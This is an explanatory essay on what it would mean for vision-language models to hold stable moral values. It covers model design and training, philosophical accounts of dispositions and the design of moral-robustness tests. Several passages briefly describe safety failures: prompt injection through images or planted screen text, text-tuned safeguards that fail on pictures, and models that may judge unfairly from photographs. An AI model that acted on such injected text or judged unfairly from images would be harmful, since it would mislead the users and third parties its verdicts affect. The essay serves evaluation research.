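# Stable moral values in vision-language models: what the claim means and what evidence would support it

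## How a model reads images and where it gets its moral training

A vision-language model (VLM) is an artificial intelligence system that takes images and text as input and answers in text. Most VLMs are built on large language models, the systems behind text chatbots, which compose an answer by predicting one token (a word or a piece of a word) after another. People can give a VLM a photograph and ask it to read a sign or count the cups on a table. They can also ask a moral question about the scene, and the model will usually give a verdict (its answer on that one case), such as "morally wrong" or "not morally wrong".

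It is harder to establish that a vision-language model (VLM) has stable moral values than that its verdicts look sensible. A text-only model receives every moral case as a description, in which somebody has already picked out what matters. A VLM can receive the same case as a picture, and may give a different verdict on the picture than on the description. Explaining how this can happen requires knowing how a picture enters the model and which parts of the training shape its moral behaviour.

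A model might be shown a photograph of an adult gripping a crying child's arm at a kerb and asked whether the adult is acting wrongly. Most people would approve of the grip if the child was about to step in front of a van, but many would not if the adult was punishing the child for crying. The van may be outside the frame, and the photograph cannot show what happened a minute earlier. A written version would normally make these facts clear in a sentence.

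### From picture to answer

A typical VLM has three parts. In Qwen3-VL, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, they are a vision encoder, a connector (which the developers call a "merger") and a large language model (Qwen Team, *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025).

First, the vision encoder, a neural network, divides the picture into small square patches and turns each one into a vector, a list of numbers that captures what the patch shows in its surroundings. Most of Google DeepMind's open Gemma 4 models use patches of 16 by 16 pixels, combine the vectors in each three-by-three block of patches into one, and pass that vector to the language model, according to *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (Gemma Team, 2026). The cap on vectors per picture ranges from 70 to 1,120. Under a cap of 280, the report's resizing rule turns an ordinary photograph, one and a half times as wide as it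 is high, into a grid of 20 by 13 blocks, or 260 vectors. Under the lowest cap, the grid shrinks to 10 by 6, and the adult's hand and the child's arm may well fall into a single block. With less detail, the largest Gemma 4 model's score on a test of questions about infographics fell from 92.0 at the highest cap to 82.8 at 280.

The connector then maps the picture's vectors into the space in which the language model represents each text token as a vector. In Qwen3-VL, the connector is a small two-layer network that also merges each group of four neighbouring vectors into one. The model has a second route for fine visual detail, which feeds features from three levels of the encoder into the first three layers of the language model.

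The language model then produces the answer. It receives the picture's vectors alongside those of the question and handles them like the vector of any other token, as *A failure of Imagination* (2026) explains for the older Qwen2.5-VL. Each word of the answer depends on the patches, the question and the words already produced. The model does not have to write a description of the scene before it gives a verdict. The kerb photograph and the sentence "an adult grips a crying child's arm at a kerb" therefore reach the language model as very different inputs, even if a person would say they show the same event.

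Among recent designs, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 has no vision encoder. It uses a single matrix multiplication to map raw squares of pixels directly into the language model's input space. The open model Apertus 1.5, developed by Swiss universities, uses a separate program to convert each picture beforehand into codes from a list of 131,072. The language model processes these codes as if they were extra vocabulary (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026, *Apertus 1.5*). In all these designs, one language model produces the verdict, whether the case is presented in words or as an image.

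### The order of training

Developers usually start from a language model that they or others have already trained on a very large body of text. *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) sets out the steps that typically follow:

1. Developers train a vision encoder or, more often, take over an existing one.
2. They train the connector, usually while the encoder and the language model stay frozen, meaning that their parameters do not change.
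3. They unfreeze all the parts and train them on example questions and answers (supervised fine-tuning, or instruction tuning).
4. They apply reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a scoring system rates them, and the training makes highly rated answers more likely.

Many developers add a long period of joint training between the second and third steps. For Qwen3-VL, the connector stage used about 67 billion tokens. Next came two stages of about a trillion tokens each, on a mix of text-only and image-text data, and then a shorter stage for very long inputs. Another approach, native multimodal pre-training, introduces images early, while the language model is still learning language. According to *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report*, this approach could integrate vision and language more closely, but it needs far more image-text data and can make early training unstable.

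The order of training matters for moral questions because the language model has usually learned from an enormous amount of writing about right and wrong before it processes any images.

### Where human feedback and written principles come in

During pre-training, developers influence moral behaviour mainly by choosing and filtering data. The Gemma Team filters its data to lower the risk of unsafe output, and warns that models trained on large amounts of text and images can reflect the social and cultural biases in that data. Fine-tuning gives developers more direct control, because the model learns to imitate example answers. The Qwen Team assembled about 1.2 million fine-tuning examples and removed question-and-answer pairs that were off-topic or could lead to harmful content.

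In preference training, developers gather several answers to the same prompt, people or other models mark the better ones, and the training shifts the model towards those answers. The method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when people mark the answers and developers use reinforcement learning to adjust the model. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026), a survey of models that handle several media, places most preference and safety data at this late stage of training.

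The share of this that is strictly moral training varies a good deal. In the general reinforcement learning of Qwen3-VL, two other Qwen models serve as judges, and the stated aims for open-ended questions are helpfulness, factual accuracy and suitable style. None of these directly concerns the adult at the kerb. If Qwen3-VL produces answers that condemn the grip, that tendency probably comes more from its text, examples and filters than from any explicit training about adults and children.

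Some written principles cover only what a model produces, while others are broader. Google's safety policies for Gemma 4 list content the model should not produce: material that sexually exploits children, dangerous content such as the promotion of suicide, sexually explicit content, hate speech and harassment. A model could obey all these rules and still judge the kerb scene badly, because they do not cover the conduct of people in a photograph. The Apertus charter is meant as a broader, published statement of the principles behind the models' behaviour, and the developers gave it its own training stage, called "charter alignment".

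The Apertus documentation is also the most useful source on how much of the moral training includes images. Xu and colleagues label each stage as multimodal or text-only. Continued pre-training, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers all include images. By elimination, the two stages that deal most directly with values are text-only. These are preference optimisation, which uses pairs of better and worse answers, and charter alignment. The larger of the two released models, with 70 billion parameters, skips charter alignment.

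Other developers mix their data differently. Two thirds of Qwen3-VL's fine-tuning examples contain an image or a video, but the stage in which it learns from a stronger "teacher" model uses only text. *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) reports nine text samples for every multimodal sample in the first phase of fine-tuning. These shares are weak evidence about moral training, since the images are largely charts, documents, diagrams and everyday objects. The Gemma Team reports that, with safety filters switched off, its models produced "minimal policy violations" on image inputs as well as on text. This is the developer's own finding, without published rates, and it concerns forbidden content.

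So a model may judge the kerb photograph using moral training that contained no photographs. Whether such training carries over to images has to be tested. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* that safeguards tuned on text fail to constrain what the same models do with images. Whether adding vision disturbs the safety training that a language model already had is a separate question.

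### Two ways of sorting moral topics

Researchers who test VLMs need a list of moral topics so that a benchmark (a standard set of test cases) covers a range of moral issues. They have mostly borrowed their lists from psychology.

Yang and colleagues use moral foundations theory, which comes from the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Jesse Graham. It holds that moral intuitions rest on five foundations, each paired here with its violation: care and harm, fairness and cheating, loyalty and betrayal, authority and subversion, and purity and degradation. The foundations are supposed to occur across cultures, though people and societies weigh them differently. Researchers can then write dilemmas as conflicts within or between foundations. Some dilemmas in the Yang benchmark stay within one foundation, such as a choice between the lives of two groups, where both options involve care. Others set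 two foundations against each other, such as fairness and loyalty when a fair procedure would go against a friend. The kerb case involves care, because the child is in distress and perhaps in danger, and also authority if the adult is a parent enforcing an order.

Domain theory comes from the developmental psychologist Elliot Turiel, who argued that people reason about social life in distinct domains and treat an injury to another person differently from a breach of convention. The benchmark MORALISE builds on this idea. *Do VLMs Have a Moral Backbone?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as covering 13 moral topics in personal, interpersonal and societal domains. Each case pairs an image with a text, and a human expert supplies the reference label, which may concern the verdict or the norm at stake. The kerb case would most naturally count as interpersonal, though a tester interested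 in what a society permits parents to do could classify it as societal.

Moral foundations theory sorts cases by the kind of concern they raise, while the three domains of MORALISE sort them by sphere of life, so results reported under one scheme do not translate directly into the other. Both schemes describe how people think about morality, but neither supplies a benchmark's correct answers. Those usually come from human annotators, who may disagree with annotators elsewhere. *MM-SCALE* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2026) states that alignment in its benchmark means agreement with English-speaking annotators in the United States and Britain.

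### Why this is a safety problem

A developer or a customer may approve a model based on text tests and then connect it to a camera or a screen. Yang and colleagues have household robots and autonomous vehicles in mind, Liu and colleagues add medical decisions and education, and Park and colleagues name content moderation and assistive advice. Another use is in computer-use agents, programs that operate a computer on a user's behalf. The Qwen Team trained Qwen3-VL on multi-step tasks in desktop, mobile and web interfaces, which the model has to read from the screen. The screen may show somebody's private photographs or text that a stranger has planted there. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* lists screenshots and text hidden in images as sources of safety failures.

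In such settings, a system may act on a wrong verdict. A moderation system that misjudges the kerb photograph might delete a parent's post or report the parent for abuse. It might also leave up a picture of real abuse. A household robot with a camera might step between an adult and a child while the adult's grip is keeping the child out of the road.

Text tests can miss such errors because the moral judgment often depends on the picture. Park and colleagues paired 21,977 written actions with images and asked annotators whether the text, the image or both had determined their moral rating. Annotators said the text alone had determined it for 4,027 actions, about 18 per cent. In one scenario, an overheated person accepts an opened bottle of water from an older stranger. The action sounds risky from the text alone, but the image shows a worried older adult in a public place in daylight, and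 the annotators rated the action neutral. The 18 per cent figure shows how much a text-only test could miss in cases of this kind, but it can't be generalised to all moral situations, because the researchers kept only situations that a picture can at least partly show and used image generators to make the pictures.

In October 2026 Xu and colleagues published two models of this type, the Apertus 1.5 models, on the platform Hugging Face, under a licence that lets developers build them into products. Anyone who accepts an acceptable-use policy can download them, and those who deploy them get updates the same way. Before release, the models' developers ran manual checks that covered weapons, cyberattacks, disinformation, harmful health advice, defamation, and prompt injection (instructions hidden in a model's input) through media other than text. These are all ways a user or an attacker could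 get something harmful out of a model. The downloaded models accept images, so a company that has tried one on typed questions can give it camera frames without further training.

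## What it means for a model to have a value

People often predict how a model will judge new cases by attributing a value to it. For example, a company that has tested a model on typed questions and now wants to connect it to a camera might say that the model values the safety of children, and expect it to judge new pictures accordingly. The claim that a model has a value can mean at least four things, and evidence for one may not be evidence for another.

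### Four readings of "the model values X"

In the least demanding sense, a value is a regularity in a model's outputs. The claim that a model values children's safety is true if its recorded answers favour children's safety far more often than chance would produce, and false otherwise. This is easy to check, but the claim covers only the cases somebody has tried. A record of 500 typed answers doesn't cover the model's response to the kerb photograph. The cause of the pattern doesn't matter, so a crude filter that rejected every sentence containing both "hit" and "child" could produce a good record.

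On another reading, a value is a disposition, a property defined by what a thing would do under given conditions. Salt, for example, is soluble even if it is never put in water. *AI Wellbeing* (2025), a philosophical paper on AI agents built from language models, quotes a definition of this kind from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, on which to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. In the kerb example, a model that values children's safety would give verdicts that protect children, provided it had the facts right. If it mistook the road for a playground, it might condemn the grip out of the same concern that should have made it approve. A bad verdict therefore counts against the disposition only if the model understood the scene. The paper also separates narrow accounts, which leave conscious experience out of the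 definition, from wide accounts, which include it, and tests of verdicts bear on the narrow kind.

One failure rarely shows that a model lacks a disposition, since even a fragile cup sometimes survives a fall. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Dispositions* (2006), David Manley and Ryan Wasserman hold that a thing is disposed to do M in condition C if it would do M in a suitable proportion of the possible C-cases. On this definition, dispositions come in degrees, so one model can be more disposed to protect children than another. One objection in the entry is that nobody has a good way of weighing the cases against each other. Benchmark builders face a practical version of this problem, because two models may each fail on 5 per cent of the pictures while one of them fails only on pictures of real abuse.

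On the third reading, a model has values if a single ranking predicts its choices, even when the questions are reworded. If it ranks a child's safety above politeness, and politeness above speed, it should also rank safety above speed. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines a model's values as a latent, stable preference structure that shows in its judgements across contexts.

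This reading is based on interpretationism, the philosophical view that a system has beliefs and desires, roughly, if and only if its behaviour is well explained by supposing that it has them and is rational (Lederman and Mahowald, *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, 2024). The view does not require any particular internal mechanism.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, turned this idea into a measurement, though for beliefs and not for values. They used 500 cases in each of three areas: whether a patient needs a test for kidney disease, whether a player in a party game is secretly the werewolf, and how a social science experiment came out. For every case they put 16 questions to the model about the same unknown fact. Some asked for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. They then supposed that one hidden number *z*,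 between 0 and 1, lay behind all 16 answers. For a yes-or-no decision *j*, their model was

logit Pr(yes) = *a*ⱼ + *b*ⱼ · logit(*z*)

where logit(*p*) is the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), and *a*ⱼ and *b*ⱼ are constants for that question. This is a strict assumption, because a stronger belief has to push a given decision steadily in one direction. The researchers estimated *z* from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order roughly 80 to 95 per cent of the time. For weaker models they did much worse.

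A tester could do the same with a value by estimating from typed choices how much weight a model gives to a child's safety, then using that estimate to predict its choices about photographs. The belief results don't guarantee that this would work, since the cases were all text and each had a factual answer. Coherence is also limited evidence. A model that always put speed above children's safety would be perfectly coherent, and a model with one consistent ranking for text and a different one for pictures would be coherent within each format.

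On the most demanding reading, a value is an internal state that causes the behaviour. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein survey what philosophers have required of such states. The state should carry information about the world and affect what the system does. Some theories also require that it take part in recognisable reasoning, that its structure mirror that of the thing it represents, or that some process of selection produced it.

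Their main example is Othello-GPT, a small language model that other researchers trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without the rules or a picture of the board. The researchers then trained a probe, a separate program that reads the model's internal activity and predicts whether each of the 64 squares is black, white or empty. The probe was wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time. Because a probe might pick up information that the model never uses, the researchers also edited the activity as if a square had changed colour, and the model's predicted moves changed to fit the edited board.

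For a value, the corresponding experiment would look for an internal state that tracks danger to a child, alter it, and see whether the model's verdict changes. If the verdict stays the same, that state is not the value. Even if the verdict changes, that would not be enough to show that the model values children's safety, because a model also needs to represent harm to children to write a convincing villain. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models have internal representations of the world, but they find the evidence inconclusive on whether the models also have robust dispositions to act, which nearly every theory of desire requires.

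A VLM's language model processes both pictures and words as vectors, so a described danger and a photographed one could activate the same internal state. Whether they do in a particular model has to be tested.

### Strong and weak alignment

A system can have a good record of moral behavior while understanding very little about why that behavior matters. Khamassi, Nahon and Chatila (2024), in *Strong and weak alignment of large language models with human values*, call this weak alignment. In their example, a system can protect privacy without understanding what it means to anyone, provided a developer can list the kinds of personal data it must not disclose. Dignity is harder to protect this way, because nobody can list in advance all the ways of violating it.

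Strong alignment, as Khamassi and colleagues define it, requires a system to understand what human values are, reason about people's intentions, and represent the causal effects of actions. The kerb photograph calls for all three abilities, because the model has to understand why a child's safety and distress both matter, work out whether the adult means to rescue or to punish, and predict what would happen if the adult let go. Khamassi and colleagues accept that a system with these abilities could still be misaligned, because it ranks values differently or intends to do harm.

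They tested the distinction on ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot. All three answered acceptably when a question named dignity, such as whether a policeman who ordered an Indian man off a pavement in nineteenth-century South Africa had violated the man's dignity. The researchers also wrote four scenarios in which a value was at risk but the question did not point to it. With three chatbots, that made twelve trials, which produced one clear success, two mixed results and nine failures. The chatbots date from 2023 and 2024, so the failure rate is a poor guide to current models, and four scenarios is a very small sample. Comparing named and unnamed values is still a useful test, and it suits pictures because written cases often contain a word such as "humiliated" or "unsafe", but photographs rarely do.

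*Virtues for AI* draws a similar division between two kinds of virtue, which Ohlhorst describes as excellent dispositions. A reliabilist virtue reliably delivers something good, as a skilled archer reliably hits the target. A responsibilist virtue must also be governed by good motivation. Ohlhorst thinks many existing AI systems lack the resources for responsibilist virtues, and he describes a cautious option of studying only reliabilist ones until there are systems that people can seriously call agents. On that approach, a model could have a value in a modest sense without having good motives. Whether it reaches its verdicts for the right reasons is a question of moral competence.

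### A value that is present but blocked

A model that condemns an act when it reads about it, but excuses the same act when it sees it, may still have the relevant value. Philosophers who study dispositions have a standard example that shows why.

On the simplest theory, an object is disposed to break when struck if and only if it would break if somebody struck it. But a fragile glass packed in foam wouldn't break if somebody struck it, and most people would still call it fragile. The foam masks the disposition, which means it blocks the process by which a blow normally breaks the glass, without changing the glass itself.

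The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two related cases. In the first, a device senses that a conductor is about to touch a live wire and makes the wire dead just in time. The test itself removes the disposition, and philosophers call the device a fink. In the second, someone who hates styrofoam hears the sound a styrofoam dish makes when struck and tears the dish apart. The dish was not fragile, but it behaved as if it were, and the styrofoam hater counts as a mimicker.

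All three have counterparts in a model:

- **Mask.** An operator instructs the model never to comment on people in photographs. It declines to judge the kerb scene, and its usual verdict returns once the operator removes the instruction.
- **Fink.** A picture or a long exchange puts the conversation into a state in which the model no longer tends to protect the child. In *Finkish Dispositions* (1997), the philosopher David Lewis observes that ordinary dispositions come and go like this: annoyances can make a man irascible, and quiet can soothe him again.
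- **Mimicker.** A separate filter rejects every image of an adult holding a child. The system appears protective, though the model behind the filter may have no such tendency.

A changed verdict can mean that the model lacks the value or that something is keeping the value from affecting the verdict, and the verdict alone doesn't show which. A tester can find out by removing the suspected obstacle. If that obstacle is the image format, the tester can give the model the same facts in words and see whether the protective verdict returns.

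Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen reject the usual description of the packed glass. They argue that, while the foam is on, the glass is not disposed to break when struck. It has only the narrower disposition to break when struck without packing. By the same reasoning, a model that protects children only in text has a disposition to protect children in text, rather than a general value that pictures block. Their opponents reply that fragility belongs to the glass itself, since an exact copy without the foam would plainly be fragile and the two differ only in their surroundings.

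That reply is weaker for a VLM, because the interference may come from part of the model itself. An operator's instruction is like foam, since anyone with access can remove it, but the vision encoder and the connector are built in, and every picture passes through them. Philosophers disagree about whether a thing can mask its own disposition. Choi argues that a glass is not fragile if its own make-up would destroy its brittle structure at the moment it was struck. Others, including Randolph Clarke, hold that something inside an object can block its disposition without removing it. If Choi is right, a model whose visual parts always prevented the protective verdict would lack the value when judging pictures.

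A developer could also use masking to explain away any failure. The encyclopedia entry reports a similar worry about theories that add the phrase "under standard conditions", which may end up claiming only that the glass would break unless it didn't. For a claim of masking to be informative, the developer has to name the obstacle and predict that the verdict will return once it is removed. Whether the value is masked or missing may make no practical difference to the company with the camera, because its cameras will supply pictures whatever the cause of the error. It matters more to the developer, who can delete an instruction in a minute but may have to retrain a model that never learned the value.

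### The situationist argument against character

The same doubt about standing tendencies has a long history in the study of people. Gilbert Harman, in a 1999 article, and John Doris, in his book *Lack of Character* (2002), used experiments in social psychology to argue that ordinary ideas about character are mistaken. The position is known as situationism. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person with a broad trait, such as compassion, acts on it in most situations that call for it, including unfamiliar ones.
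2. If such traits were common, measures of character would predict who helps, and morally trivial details of the setting would matter little.
3. Experiments find that trivial details matter a great deal and that measures of character predict little.
4. Broad traits are therefore rare, and it is a mistake to explain most behaviour by them.

Harman drew the more radical conclusion, that there may be no character traits of the ordinary sort at all.

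The Good Samaritan study is one of the best-known experiments behind the third premise. Darley and Batson (1973) recruited students at Princeton Theological Seminary for *From Jerusalem to Jericho* and gave them questionnaires about the nature of their religious commitment. Each student later came in alone to prepare a short talk, either on the parable of the Good Samaritan or on careers for seminary graduates. An assistant then sent him to another building, telling some students that they were late, some that the next assistant was ready for them, and some that they had a few minutes to spare. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, who coughed twice and groaned.

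Of the 40 students in the analysis, 16 offered some help. The rate was 63 per cent among those with time to spare, 45 per cent in the middle group and 10 per cent among those in a hurry. Of the students about to speak on the Good Samaritan, 53 per cent helped, compared with 29 per cent of those about to speak on careers, but the difference was not statistically significant. The questionnaires did not predict who would help.

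One reply is that the sample was small. The percentages fit 5 helpers out of 8, 10 out of 22, and 1 out of 10, so a few different decisions would have changed the results. The 24-point gap between the two topics is also large, and a study of 40 people could easily miss a real effect of that size. Another reply is that the researchers watched each student only once, so the study compares different people in different settings, while the first premise is about how one person behaves across many settings.

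Darley and Batson supply two further replies. In interviews afterwards, almost all the hurried students recalled the man as possibly needing help, but some had not realized this, or seen that they had an ethical decision to make, as they passed him. Others did notice, and arrived anxious. They were hurrying because the experimenter was relying on them, so they faced a conflict between helping him and helping the man. A compassionate person might fail to stop in either case. The researchers also found that religious outlook was related to the kind of help the 16 helpers gave, though not to whether a student helped. Some helpers listened to what the man said he needed, while others persisted with their own plan.

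Defenders of virtue ethics add that virtue was always supposed to be rare and hard to acquire, so even if most people lack compassion as a settled trait, that does not show that the trait is impossible. This is a substantial concession, though, because they can no longer expect an ordinary person's decency to carry over from one setting to another.

These replies apply to VLMs to different degrees. The complaint about single observations largely disappears, since a tester can give the same model thousands of cases and change one detail at a time. The reply about perception remains strong, because a model may miss the danger in a photograph much as a hurried student missed the man in the doorway. The reply about conflict is much weaker when a description and a picture convey the same facts, because the switch from text to image gives no reason to judge the scene differently, whereas being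 late gives a person some reason to walk on.

### Fair in text and unfair in images

Doris accepted that people have local traits, which hold reliably within a narrow range of situations. He distinguished these from broad traits, which hold across very different situations. Somebody may be dependably brave when sailing in rough weather with friends but show no unusual courage elsewhere. That bravery is real, and the friends can count on it at sea, but they would be wrong to expect it from the same person in a burning house.

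A VLM could be fair in text and unfair in images. For example, a model that helps shortlist job applicants might score two written applications of equal merit equally, whatever names they carry and however the tester rephrases the question. When the same applications include photographs, it might regularly score one group of faces lower. The model would have a local trait, fairness towards written applications, and an employer who had tested it only on text would probably mistake this for fairness in general.

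To show that a model's fairness is a local trait limited to text, a tester needs more than one pair of differing scores. The model must score fairly on text across many applicants and wordings, and unfairly across many photographs. If its text scores were also inconsistent, it would not have even the local trait. If the unfairness appeared only with dark or blurred photographs, difficulty perceiving the images would be a better explanation than a missing value.

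Claims about local traits can be abused, because a defender can always narrow the range until it excludes the failures. Knowing that a model is fair in text is useful to an employer. But if the claim covers only one day's prompts, with the names in alphabetical order, it describes a regularity in past results rather than a disposition. A local trait should at least predict new cases inside its stated range.

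If Yang and colleagues are right about safeguards tuned on text, those safeguards give a model something close to a local trait.

### Whether the model only plays a character

A more thorough sceptic would say that all of this looks for values in the wrong place, because the model plays characters without holding their values. A language model learns from the writing of many people, and it can continue a text in the voice of a saint, a bureaucrat or a murderer. Later training makes one character, the helpful assistant, the default. When the assistant condemns cruelty, the sceptic argues, it does so as a character in a play would, and a different prompt can produce a character who enjoys cruelty. Murray Shanahan and colleagues gave the best-known statement of this role-play view in 2023.

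Sceptics can point to real instability in models. Goldstein and Levinstein, citing Shanahan and others, note that a slightly different question can produce very different behaviour. They consider this potentially the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires. They also report the philosopher Raphaël Millière's argument that current training methods create only shallow tendencies, which depend on the prompt and involve no real weighing of norms. On this view, an assistant's apparent goals may be a patchwork of influences from early training, fine-tuning, the operator's instructions and the user's request.

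Goldstein and Levinstein sketch two answers. The first is that each conversation produces a separate agent with its own goals, so that one wants to win at chess and another wants to write a poem. On this view we can still say that models have desires, but a value that lasts for one conversation gives no assurance about the next. The second answer is that one steady goal, such as pleasing the user, lies beneath the changing behaviour. That may well be true, but it would count against the claim that a model values children's safety, because a model that wanted above all to please the user would protect a child only when the user wanted the child protected.

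A better reply treats a value as a disposition. If the assistant character appears in nearly all ordinary use, condemns cruelty in many kinds of new cases, and gives way only under elaborate prompting, then the system has a stable tendency to condemn cruelty under ordinary conditions, whatever we call the process that produces it. A household robot run by the model would act on the character's judgments, and there is no separate actor behind the character who later drops the role. The tendency persists even though each conversation starts fresh, because it is stored in the model's weights, the numbers set by training, which normally stay the same between sessions.

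The sceptic is still right that anyone who ascribes a value has to say what holds it. For beliefs, Smolin and Wilder list three candidates, which they propose to compare by measurement: the underlying model, a single running instance of it, and the model while it inhabits a particular persona. In one trial they let a model begin to reason, split the conversation into separate branches, and compared the beliefs in each. Beliefs shifted noticeably as the reasoning went on, so an instance can differ from the model it runs on. A similar comparison for values would show how much of the assistant's morality remains when the persona changes, and could show whether an image alone can weaken the assistant persona.

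### A working definition

On the dispositional reading, a value is a standing tendency to judge and choose in favour of something, and a model's individual verdicts are evidence of it. Consistent verdicts support the claim that a model has a value, a coherent ordering makes that claim more useful for prediction, and an internal cause would help to explain the tendency, but none of these is the value itself. A model can have a value without consciousness or good motives, so a weakly aligned system can have values if its tendency extends to untested cases.

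The tendency belongs to the model as people use it, with its usual instructions and default character. Each claim also needs a stated range, such as written cases, photographs or both. If a protective verdict returns after someone removes an instruction or another outside obstacle, the model had the value all along, but the obstacle masked it. If the obstacle is built into the model and affects pictures generally, the model has a local value, confined to text, even if its developers intended a broad one.

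## What it means for a value to be stable

If a value is a standing tendency, a tester has to decide how steady it must be, and against which changes. Liu and colleagues formally define a VLM as morally robust if its verdict stays the same whenever a change from a chosen set leaves the moral situation the same.

In their notation, Φ stands for the model, *I* for an image and *q* for a text query, such as the kerb photograph and the question whether the adult is acting wrongly. A template τ combines the two into one prompt and adds instructions for answering. The model then produces a response *r*:

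*r* ~ Φ(τ(*I*, *q*))

The sign ~ means that the model draws *r* from all the responses it might give, so the same prompt can lead to different responses on different occasions. A fixed rule reduces *r* to a verdict *ŷ*, which belongs to a set *Y* of permitted verdicts. For judgements of wrongness, *Y* has two members, "not morally wrong" and "morally wrong", and the template tells the model to reply with a single letter. 𝒫 is the set of changes, *P* is one change from that set, and *ŷ*ₚ is the verdict after the change. A change can affect the picture, the text, the opening words of the response or the conversation that follows. The model fails a case when

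*ŷ*ₚ ≠ *ŷ*

and its flip rate is the share of cases it fails.

Liu and colleagues also write *y*, without the hat, for the human expert's label, but the failure condition doesn't use *y*. So a model could disagree with the expert on every case and still count as perfectly robust.

### Why never changing is not enough

A model that answers "morally wrong" to everything never changes its verdict. It would condemn the adult at the kerb for gripping the child's arm, for letting go of it and for buying the child an ice cream. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026) call invariance necessary but not sufficient, because a model that always gave the same generic answer would look perfectly invariant and have no moral sensitivity. Liu and colleagues found a milder form of this problem. Some older LLaVA models rarely changed their verdicts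 when the researchers altered the picture, apparently because they processed too little of the picture for the alteration to matter.

A fair test therefore also needs alterations that ought to change the verdict. The simple score below is only an illustration made up for this purpose, not a published metric:

*S* = (share of relevant alterations that change the verdict) − (share of irrelevant alterations that change it)

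This measure has the same form as Youden's index, a statistic for medical tests that equals the share of ill people the test flags minus the share of healthy people it flags. Three hypothetical models, each tested on 100 alterations of each kind, show how the measure behaves.

| Invented model | Changes on 100 relevant alterations | Changes on 100 irrelevant alterations | *S* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant (always "wrong") | 0 | 0 | 0 |
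| Erratic | 45 | 40 | 0.05 |
| Responsive | 90 | 5 | 0.85 |

The constant model never changes its verdict after irrelevant alterations, but this does not raise its score. The erratic model changes its verdict often, but almost as often after irrelevant alterations as after relevant ones, and its score of 0.05 may not differ from zero. With 100 independent alterations of each kind, the 95 per cent interval for that score runs from about −0.09 to 0.19. The interval for the responsive model runs from 0.78 to 0.92.

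A tester should publish both rates as well as the difference. A model with 60 relevant changes and 10 irrelevant ones scores 0.50, and so does a model with 50 relevant changes and no irrelevant ones. A company that worries about missed emergencies might prefer the first, while one that worries about users changing irrelevant details to get a better verdict would prefer the second. *S* also doesn't measure the direction in which a verdict changes. A model that approved of every assault and condemned every rescue would score a perfect 1, because its verdict would change when, and only when, the relevant facts did.

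### Which changes ought to matter

A tester has to sort the alterations before calculating either rate. In the kerb case, some are easy to sort. Changing the light from midday to evening shouldn't change the verdict, provided the picture still shows everything that matters. If the dusk hides an approaching van, the tester has removed a relevant fact. It also shouldn't matter whether the text says the adult is "gripping" the child's arm or "holding it tightly".

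Other changes to the scene are clearly relevant. A model that judged the grip wrong should revise that judgment if a car is approaching. If the adult is a stranger and the road is empty, a model that judged the scene to be ordinary parenting should identify a possible abduction.

Suppose the tester adds that the child kicked a smaller boy a minute earlier. Someone who thinks children can deserve rough treatment will count this as a partial defence of the adult, but someone who thinks hurting a child is wrong whatever the child has done will give it no weight. A person who judges acts by their results will ask whether the grip makes another kick less likely. These three people can agree on every fact about the scene and still disagree about whether it is a failure for the model to change its verdict.

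The disagreement affects the score even when the model's answers stay the same. Suppose the responsive model also faces 50 disputed alterations and changes its verdict on 30 of them. If the tester leaves them out, *S* stays at 0.85. If the tester counts them as irrelevant, the model has 35 unwarranted changes out of 150 and *S* falls to 0.67. If the tester counts them as relevant, the model has 120 warranted changes out of 150 and *S* is 0.75.

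Published flip rates depend on the same kind of choice. For one of their tests, Liu and colleagues had another model invent a historical or cultural background for each scene. They count any resulting change of verdict as a failure because, in their view, the background does not change the underlying wrong. But their instructions asked for a background that would reverse the scene's moral status. If a background did so, a change of verdict could be the right response, at least for someone who thinks such circumstances matter. Part of the flip rate on this test therefore reflects the researchers' view of how far context can excuse an act.

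van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, handle the problem more cautiously. They took 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Some of their edits preserve the dilemma, such as a change to the weather. Others add to it, such as a narrator's admission that "this isn't the first time I've reacted this way". That sentence is close to the claim about the child's past. The researchers allow that a changed verdict after such an addition may be a reasonable response to new evidence, or may show that a turn of phrase swayed the model.

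A tester could try to avoid relying on moral theory by measuring which changes to a dilemma shift people's judgments. Sauter and Schirmer (2026) took this approach in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*. They gave 22 models text dilemmas about breaking a moral rule, then rewrote the dilemmas to spell out the good the act would do, describe the victim's suffering vividly, or turn a stranger into a relative or friend. Most of the average shifts were between 5 and 15 percentage points towards breaking the rule. A survey of 132 people on 20 of the scenarios found shifts in the same direction. People's judgments shifted most when the person in danger was a relative or friend (12.2 points) and least when the text spelled out the consequences (8.3 points), whereas most of the models responded most to the consequences.

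How often a model agreed with people on the original dilemmas was a poor guide to whether its answers shifted as theirs did. The older open model OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B matched the survey on only 35 per cent of the original scenarios, but its shifts in response to vivid suffering followed the human pattern fairly closely, with a correlation of 0.61. Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched on 50 per cent, but its shifts for relatives and friends had almost no relation to the human ones (0.09). Correlations over 20 scenarios are imprecise, but testing only the original scenarios would not have revealed this difference in how the models shifted.

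The survey does not settle whether people are right to shift. A strict impartialist, who holds that a man's life counts the same no matter whose brother he is, would fault both the models and the survey respondents. Using human shifts as the standard assumes that ordinary partiality is acceptable, which is also a moral view.

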